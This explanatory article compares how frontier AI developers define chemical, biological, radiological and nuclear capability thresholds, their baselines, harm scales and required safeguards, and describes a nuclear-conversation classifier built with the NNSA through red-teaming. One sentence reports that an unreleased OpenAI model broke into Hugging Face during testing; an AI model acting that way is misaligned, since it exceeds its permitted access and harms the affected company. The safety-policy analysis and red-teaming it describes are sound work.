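# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

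## What is a CBRN capability threshold, and why do AI developers set one?

A CBRN capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer commits to putting stronger protections around a model, because a model that capable could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The developer describes the level in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the frameworks' other common concerns.

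These policies deal with frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the British government's definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The frontier therefore moves, and the paper's examples (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra) have long since fallen behind it. Although nobody builds these models for weapons work, much of what they learn is dual-use. The paper gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines but might also help terrorists develop new toxins.

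### The if-then structure

Anthropic's chief executive gave the reasoning behind these policies in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Developers can predict that their models will get better in general as they train them with more computing power, but they cannot predict when a model will gain a particular skill, including a dangerous one. Amodei compared this to a hypothetical carmaker whose new cars would each have some chance of gaining a new power, such as a rocket boost. A developer therefore cannot list its dangerous models ahead of time, but it can promise that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company will not release it, or train a stronger one, until certain safeguards are in place.

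To keep the promise, the developer first works out how someone might misuse a model and writes down the level of ability at which the misuse becomes a serious prospect. It then tests its models for that ability repeatedly, since a capability can emerge partway through training. Once a model reaches the level, the developer applies the safeguards it has specified for that level. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) counted a model as having a capability if further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost could bring it out. Anthropic also promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic (2026) has since restructured the policy around commitments that it considers realistic for one company acting alone.

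One reason to set a capability threshold in advance is that measures against CBRN misuse may take a long time to prepare, so a developer that starts only when the danger is plain will start too late. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this reason. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Another reason is that a company that has just paid for a large training run has a strong incentive to conclude, once it sees the results, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this argument for limits on risk, and it also applies to limits on capability, at least as long as the company doesn't change the limit afterwards.

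### What counts as uplift

Most CBRN thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. A model that only repeats what a library would have supplied gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. Uplift can be written as *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance that a person succeeds with the model and *p*₀ is the chance with the baseline alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring added risk with absolute differences of this kind because percentage increases are misleading. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

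A model's uplift depends on who gets the help, what task it is for, which baseline it is compared with, and how much harm results.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers fully agree only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. This usually means novices, who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no weapons expertise. Several developers also watch for help to experts, and a model may make a difference to one group but not the other. For example, help with troubleshooting a laboratory procedure is valuable to a novice but of little use to a trained biologist, who may gain more from help with designing experiments.

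The task can range from understanding a published method to completing a whole project, and it can involve a known weapon or a new one. A threshold can also depend on how reliable the model is. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model stayed at the lower of two safety levels if it provided weapons-related information that no search engine would find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice.

Developers measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic in 2023 compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and OpenAI later settled on the tools available in 2021. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compare a model with whatever else is available at the time. The choice can decide the result. A new model exactly as capable as the best one already on the market may provide large uplift over the tools of 2021 but none over that existing model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and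 Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the drawback of each approach. A fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time. A moving one permits "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total becomes considerable, even though no single addition crosses a threshold.

A threshold also depends on the scale of harm. Anthropic's first policy concerned catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's framework, as of early 2025, referred to a mass casualty event. Help with a poisoning that kills one person is grave, but developers deal with it under their ordinary usage rules.

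A developer that has made all four choices must still judge whether the uplift a model provides is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", the terms used in the thresholds. The Forum acknowledges that these words are ambiguous. Two companies could get the same score from the same test on the same model and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### From intent to attack

To carry out an attack with a CBRN weapon, an attacker has to plan it, acquire materials and equipment, produce the weapon, and deliver it. Writers divide these stages differently, but the attacker has to complete all of them however they are divided. The probability of a completed attack is therefore the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

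Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50% chance of success at each of three stages and a 1% chance at the fourth. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 800. A model that guaranteed success at one of the easier stages would double this to 1 in 400. A model that raised the chance at the hardest stage to 10% would multiply the original overall chance by ten, to 1 in 80. Help at a single stage may therefore raise the overall chance a little or a lot, depending on how hard that stage was.

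The Frontier Model Forum similarly concludes that information alone may not get a would-be attacker past practical requirements, such as access to a laboratory or dangerous materials, and that some protections against an attack have nothing to do with AI. It therefore recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model helps with the steps that normally stop people. It also advises developers to treat the crossing of a threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards, not as a forecast that an attack will happen.

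### Why capability and not risk

The public presumably cares about risk, meaning the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Some industries set limits on it directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year, is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI developer could in principle set a similar numerical limit on how much any release may raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon.

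Nobody knows how to apply such a rule with confidence. Aviation regulators have data on past failures and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but there is little history of AI-assisted attacks. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to commit one, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Developers mostly cannot observe these things. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know their models, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Developers can, however, test what a model is able to do before they release it.

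The computing power used to train a model is even easier to measure than its capability. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations to select models for closer scrutiny. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, however, because a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may have only benign ones. Most developers have settled on capability because it is more closely related to risk than computing power is, and easier to measure than risk itself.

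A developer that considers only whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and not how likely that is, may set its capability threshold too strictly. It may also set the threshold too loosely, because the risk below a given capability level isn't necessarily tolerable. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could lead to harm, and derive the capability threshold from that. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability threshold and use the risk estimate as a check. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates are still unreliable, and that a company that wants to release its model has a motive to produce low ones.

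Capability can be hard to measure. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low. However, passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and it had not expected its pre-set levels to be so hard to apply.

### Before and after safeguards

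Developers have to assess both what a model could do for an attacker without additional safeguards and whether it is acceptable to release with them. The Frontier Model Forum defines a type of threshold for each assessment. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. An outcome-focused threshold, also called an acceptable deployment threshold, marks how much danger is acceptable once the safeguards are in place.

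In Meta's framework, doctorate-level proficiency in biology would be an enabling capability. Meta then considers whether the model, in the form it plans to release, would make a particular catastrophic scenario possible. The same model could be acceptable as a closed service but unacceptable with open weights, meaning that anyone could freely download the trained model. So a developer's announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold does not establish whether releasing it would make such a scenario possible.

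Safeguards fall into two kinds, and Anthropic's 2023 policy matched each to a kind of danger. Deployment safeguards address dangers that come from people using the model. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges, monitor accounts, and reserve some abilities for vetted customers. Other dangers come from merely possessing the model, so the developer also needs security against theft. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could run it without classifiers or monitoring. RAND, an American research organisation, grades security by the strength of the attacker it can withstand.

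Deployment safeguards have to be ready by the day a model is released, but security has to be ready earlier, because a model is worth stealing as soon as it exists. Anthropic therefore committed to having its stronger security ready before it trained a model at the higher level, and its deployment safeguards ready before it released one. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, all included deployment safeguards and eleven included security for model weights.

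### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from ARC Evals, a group within the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt it, on 19 September 2023, with a scale of AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which covered CBRN threats, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy, each on a scale from low to critical. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score each risk before and after its mitigations, and would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below.

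*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024. Of the CBRN risks, the first version covered only biosecurity, alongside autonomy, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. At the AI Seoul Summit the following week, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors.

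Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework, nine of which had capability thresholds in the sense used here. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve and calculated that a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, but still found some quantitative thresholds missing.

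## Where do the main developers draw the line today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all draw the line roughly where a model could give real help to an attacker who lacks skill or money. Their wording differs, so the same model could cross one company's line but not another's.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI intends to replace it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI made this decision because it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased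 model, might have reached the framework's top level for cyberattack capability, and because another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Neither reason concerns CBRN weapons. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early October, so the 2025 wording still applies.

### Novices and known weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for models that could help a novice with an existing kind of weapon. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and to deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

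OpenAI's equivalent is the High level in its biological and chemical category. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

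Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold differ in several ways, though they sound alike. Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it, whereas OpenAI's covers only creating one. Under a literal reading, a model that helped novices build a weapon but not use it would be High at OpenAI but might not reach CB-1. Help with buying or stealing a weapon counts towards CB-1 but does not appear to count towards High.

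OpenAI's word "relevant" could also matter, because a computer science graduate has a basic technical background by Anthropic's example, but perhaps not one relevant to making a biological weapon. In an experiment, biology graduates may do better without the model than computer scientists would, but they may also be better able to use its advice, so their measured uplift could be larger or smaller.

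The largest gap in OpenAI's wording is the word "enables". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a hundredfold increase, 99 out of 100 novices would still fail. Whether this is alarming depends on how many people would try. Anthropic's wording, "significantly help", doesn't depend on whether the novice ends up able to succeed, but it leaves open how much help is significant.

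OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting Californian and European legal requirements, repeats the wording of High as the second of three CBRN tiers and adds examples of what it means. A model at that tier gives accurate, detailed information suited to the user's situation, much as a subject-matter expert would in conversation. A non-specialist would struggle to find this information on the open internet or in manuals, and it lets the user troubleshoot successfully.

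The examples for the tier below include a model that gives step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters, and one that troubleshoots common failures unprompted. So a model could produce a detailed laboratory protocol and still be below the line. The tiers seem to differ in whether the model's help would get a beginner through the problems that a protocol doesn't cover, but the examples don't show what share of beginners must succeed.

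### Novel weapons and scarce experts

A model reaches CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which Anthropic considers currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model must enable a well-resourced team to take a new agent from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

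The footnotes contain most of the precise details. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes. The specialists number, for example, in the hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. The weapon must be capable of causing consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

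The choice of team determines how much the model has to contribute. A team of beginners would need it to supply nearly everything, while a team that included a world-leading specialist would have nobody for it to replace. Anthropic chose a team that it thinks a real attacker could assemble. The number of specialists also matters, because if tens of thousands of people could do the work, the team could probably hire one, and a model that replaced that person would remove a much smaller obstacle.

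To "functionally substitute" for a specialist, a model must make recruiting one unnecessary, though it doesn't have to match the specialist in every respect. A model that halved the time a specialist needed would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it wouldn't meet this demanding threshold because the team would still need the specialist. Anthropic adopted a revised form of the threshold in May 2026, saying that it wanted to track the threat more closely.

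A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous novel threat is one comparable to a new agent in Class A, a category that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for the most dangerous biological agents.

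The automation route covers regulated agents as well as new ones, and it does not mention a human user. Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, capture this danger only indirectly, because both concern what people could do with a model's help. A model that could run the whole process would presumably help a novice enormously, and so reach CB-1, but only if the novice had the equipment.

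OpenAI doesn't define "expert". The word might cover anyone with a doctorate in a relevant field, or only the few hundred people Anthropic has in mind. A model that enabled an ordinary doctoral graduate to develop a novel threat would be a much bigger change than one that enabled someone who was already close to being able to do it.

### Google's threshold: resources and expected harm

Google has a single Critical Capability Level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in certain reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold does not distinguish between known and novel weapons. Attackers are defined by their resources, not their skill, so a professor working alone and a group of students with a small budget could both count.

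Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the probability of an attack from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the attack would cause harm *h*, the additional expected harm is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*. The total for several scenarios is the sum of their additional expected harms. For example, if an attack would kill 100,000 people, a model that raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds 10 expected deaths. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, a model that raises its probability from 1% to 2% also adds 10 expected deaths.

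This way of defining a threshold is attractive because it weighs both the chance of an attack and its consequences, but Google's phrase can be read in two ways. It may mean that the additional expected harm must itself be severe. If "severe" means thousands of deaths, neither model in the example comes close to that threshold. Or it may mean that the attack must be severe and the model must make it more likely, in which case both models might qualify. The second reading fits the framework's purpose better, but the text supports either.

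The framework does not give a figure for severe harm or include the reference scenarios, so an outsider cannot tell where the line is. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each CCL to catch a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

In April 2026 Google added a lower CBRN threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). Like the CCL, it covers uplift to low to medium resourced actors, but the uplift has to create a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Google gives no figure for "significant" either.

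### How much harm the thresholds concern

OpenAI is the most explicit about the scale of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Critical threshold is meant for a still larger disaster, in which a novel agent could cause millions of deaths.

The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower bar. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Yet the two documents describe the capability in the same words. A model that could help novices make a known chemical weapon capable of killing a hundred people would fit the description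 of the second legal tier, and the harm would be large enough. The model would also fit the literal wording of High, but the harm would fall well short of what OpenAI calls severe.

Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 applies only to novel weapons, and the company gives no number for known ones. A general footnote to the policy describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. If CB-1 required harm on that scale, hardly any known chemical weapon would qualify, and Anthropic would have little reason to include chemical weapons. The figure of thousands of deaths in its 2023 policy is probably a better guide, but the current policy doesn't repeat it.

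### Three baselines

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google measures uplift compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with the best AI models of 2023, and it states no baseline for known weapons.

OpenAI's and Google's baselines are close in practice because the language models of 2021 were far weaker than the chatbots that followed. Anthropic's 2023 baseline differs because it includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. Any help that GPT-4 could already give a weapons team does not count towards CB-2.

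The choice of baseline could change the result. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best models of 2023 and 12% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over the 2021 baseline and 7 over the 2023 baseline. A company that regarded 8 points as significant would conclude that the model had crossed the threshold only if it used the 2021 baseline. The choice would hardly matter if the models of 2023 gave such teams almost no help.

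All three baselines stay fixed, so once a company has a model over the threshold, any successor that is at least as capable will be over it too. The threshold is then no longer useful for telling the company's new models apart, and serves mainly to keep the safeguards in place. A fixed baseline is also awkward to test against. Few people now work with the tools of 2021, so an experimenter must recreate those conditions or estimate how people would have done in them.

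### What a crossing requires

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and safeguards against misuse before giving anyone outside the company access. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

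Before Google releases a model at either CBRN level externally, it develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, and its internal governance body must find that risk acceptable. For a model at the CCL, Google must also have a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. These deployment measures do not apply to internal use or further development, although Google recommends a level of security for models at the CCL.

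Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-1, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which are deployment and security measures that include classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users and continual testing for ways around the safeguards. For CB-2, it plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections that are at least as strong. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers.

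Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are more ambitious. At CB-2, developers should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard if its competitors don't.

| Developer | Threshold | Actor helped | Baseline | Harm | Required response |
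|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage; no figure | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | CB-2: novel weapons | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers |
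| OpenAI | High | Novices | Tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Security controls during development; misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | Potentially millions of deaths | Halt development until a Critical standard for safeguards and security exists |
| Google | CBRN uplift CCL | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Severe; no figure | Safeguards, safety case and review before external release; recommended security level |
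| Google | CBRN uplift TCL | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Significant but not severe; no figure | Safeguards and review before external release |

### Two invented models

Two imaginary models, Tutor and Colleague, would help different people. Tutor gives patient, practical guidance. If 1,000 novices attempted to make a known weapon, one would succeed with the tools of 2021 and 50 would succeed with Tutor, but experts would learn almost nothing from it. Colleague helps experts make much faster progress, but novices can't follow its answers or think of the right questions.

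OpenAI's High level is meant for models like Tutor, and most readers would probably place Tutor there. But only 50 of 1,000 novices succeed with its help, and OpenAI does not specify how many must succeed for a model to count as High. Tutor is not Critical, because it neither helps experts with novel threats nor does the work by itself.

Under Anthropic's policy, a fiftyfold rise in successes looks like significant help, so Tutor plausibly reaches CB-1. It might not if it helps with making the weapon but not with deploying it, or if the weapon is too limited to cause a catastrophe. For Google, the answer depends mostly on the weapon. Tutor may reach the CCL if the novices have modest resources and could cause severe harm, or the TCL if they could cause only significant harm.

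Colleague is harder to place. It does not meet OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices, and it would meet Critical only if it enabled experts to develop a sufficiently dangerous novel threat. If it only makes experts much better at producing known weapons, it reaches neither level. The legal framework gives a similar result, since its lowest tier includes models that provide minor uplift or lower barriers to experts. A model that helped experts make known weapons more reliably would still add to the danger, because some of them would fail without help. This weakens one possible defence of these thresholds, which is that experts can already make such weapons.

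Colleague reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if a team of recent doctoral graduates could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to take a novel weapon from design to deployment. If only world-leading specialists can benefit from it, the team still has to recruit one, and Colleague stays below CB-2. It might nevertheless be Critical under OpenAI's framework, where the person it helps only has to be an expert.

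Google's threshold can cover skilled attackers as well as novices. An expert with little money is a low-resourced actor, so Colleague could reach the CCL even if it helped only experts, and only with known weapons. It is less clear whether the threshold covers an expert on a team with millions of dollars. Such a team is well resourced in Anthropic's terms, but Google doesn't specify where "medium" ends.

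The companies would also respond differently if Colleague enabled experts to create a novel agent of the worst kind. OpenAI's text would require it to halt development. Anthropic would extend its safeguards to more uses, and Google could continue development while it prepared a safety case for release.

### Developers with a different kind of threshold

xAI has used a numerical criterion. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous information that it should refuse. This measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model could do without them. Tutor and Colleague would both pass if they refused often enough.

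It is easier to check whether a company has followed its own rule when the rule sets a number than when it uses words like "significant" or "meaningful". But the number here is not especially strict. If a model answered 5% of restricted queries, and each attempt were independent, a user who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The rate alone also does not show whether an answer would be worthless to an attacker or the one they needed.

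Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the capabilities that would make them possible. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this threshold hard to meet, because a model that only matches what attackers can already get elsewhere does not qualify. Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario without enabling it.

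Amazon's February 2025 framework is closer to CB-1 and High. Its CBRN threshold concerns expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Tutor, with 50 successes in 1,000, might not meet this threshold because it requires reliability. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, grades the uplift a model provides from low to critical and requires further review and safeguards for models in the top two grades.

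## Why do the thresholds centre on biology, and what happened to nuclear and radiological weapons?

Developers put biology first because they think a biological attack could do the most harm, and because a large part of what stops attackers is missing knowledge, which a model can supply. A nuclear weapon could also kill on a vast scale, but a group that wants to build one probably can't get the material it needs. Chemical and radiological weapons tend to have more local effects. The label CBRN groups all four by the unusual harm they can do, but they have different requirements to make, so how much a language model would help an attacker differs for each.

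### The case for biology

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for the focus. One is that a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first exposes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population and the Black Death killed 30% of Europe's. These figures don't measure what an attacker could achieve. Anthropic acknowledges that terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have so far been rare and caused limited casualties.

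The other reason is that biological materials are becoming easier to obtain. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, and standard kits and laboratory equipment are widely available. Nuclear weapons need fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which governments guard closely. Anthropic therefore expects knowledge to speed up chemical and biological weapons development much more than nuclear or radiological development.

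Suppose a model raises a group's chance of mastering the knowledge needed for either a biological or a nuclear weapon from 10% to 50%. If the group has a 50% chance of getting the biological materials, its overall chance rises from 5% to 25%. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the fissile material, its overall chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. Both overall chances grow fivefold, but the biological chance rises by 20 percentage points and the nuclear chance by 0.004.

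This argument depends on who the attacker is. A government with its own nuclear industry may already have the material, in which case knowledge could be the larger obstacle. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop CBRN weapons, but its current thresholds don't mention states. The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which do not need fissile material. A better reason to give them low priority is probably that they would cause less harm.

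Anthropic is also concerned about biological and chemical weapons because defences against them are hard to build and there may be no early warning of an attack. But one of its general criteria is to give lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Biological terrorism has been both, so the case for putting it first depends on why it has been rare. A capable model could change the pattern if attackers have mostly lacked skill, but it would change much less if few people have wanted to carry out such an attack.

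### Three ways of treating four weapons

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy.

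Biological and chemical capability meets these criteria, but according to OpenAI, nuclear and radiological capability does not. The first version of the framework covered all four types of weapon, but since April 2025 OpenAI has listed nuclear and radiological capability as a "research category". A model would have this capability if it could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or if it could help them develop or get access to a nuclear threat, or do so significantly faster, without being detected.

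OpenAI doesn't say which criterion the category fails. It can hardly be severity, at least for nuclear weapons. Measurement is the most likely candidate, because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the tracked categories have mature tests, while the company is still developing tests and threat models for the research categories.

OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for nuclear and radiological capability, so OpenAI has defined no result in this area that would require it to hold back a model. The framework suggests heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government, taking into account the complexity of handling classified information.

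Anthropic's thresholds covered all four types of weapon until February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy reduced them to chemical and biological weapons. The policy's changelog doesn't explain the omission, but the *Risk Report* published that month gives a reason related to materials and describes the narrower focus as "for the time being". That focus remained in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on that report.

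Google has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it covered only biosecurity among these risks, but it now has a single CCL for all four types of weapon. A model that gave enough help with a radiological weapon could reach the CCL even if it were useless for biology. In practice, the coverage depends on Google's unpublished reference scenarios, which could be evenly spread across the four types or nearly all biological.

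The companies' legal obligations are a separate matter, and some of the legal definitions still include all four weapons.

### Why nuclear testing needs a government

Testing whether a model gives dangerous help requires knowing whether its answers are correct. In biology, a company can hire specialists and draw on a large published literature. For nuclear weapons, some of the correct answers are classified, so an adequate answer key might be too. A company without access to that information could ask its model the questions but could not reliably tell whether a confident, detailed answer was worthless or a short one revealed a government secret.

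Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to draw out dangerous material. Anthropic does not give their findings in that account, so the public does not know how much the models could help a weapons programme.

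The partners then built a classifier to identify harmful conversations about nuclear subjects. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its announcement on 21 August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier.

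The NNSA had to keep information secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts to test the classifier, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

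The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless, so accuracy would depend almost entirely on the rate of false alarms, which the test measured on only the remaining 27% or so of prompts.

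If there were 300 prompts, about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a 1 in 12 chance of flagging none of those 81. Even a 1% rate could produce many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. If 1 in 10,000 nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would produce about 105 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught.

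Once Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real traffic, it raised some false alarms, flagging conversations about news from the Middle East that had nothing to do with misuse. Anthropic identified them as harmless through a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together to provide more context. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

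The classifier is a safeguard that gives Anthropic some protection in an area where it no longer has a threshold. It does not test a model's capability, since it would be just as accurate on conversations with a model that could provide no useful information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

### How little chemical testing developers publish

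All three companies include chemical weapons in their thresholds, but they publish few tests that would show whether a model had reached a chemical threshold. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about testing their 2025 models. It found that Anthropic conducted no chemical evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, either internally or through outside testers. The tests listed for OpenAI's GPT-5 all concerned biology, although OpenAI treated the model as High in its joint biological and chemical category.

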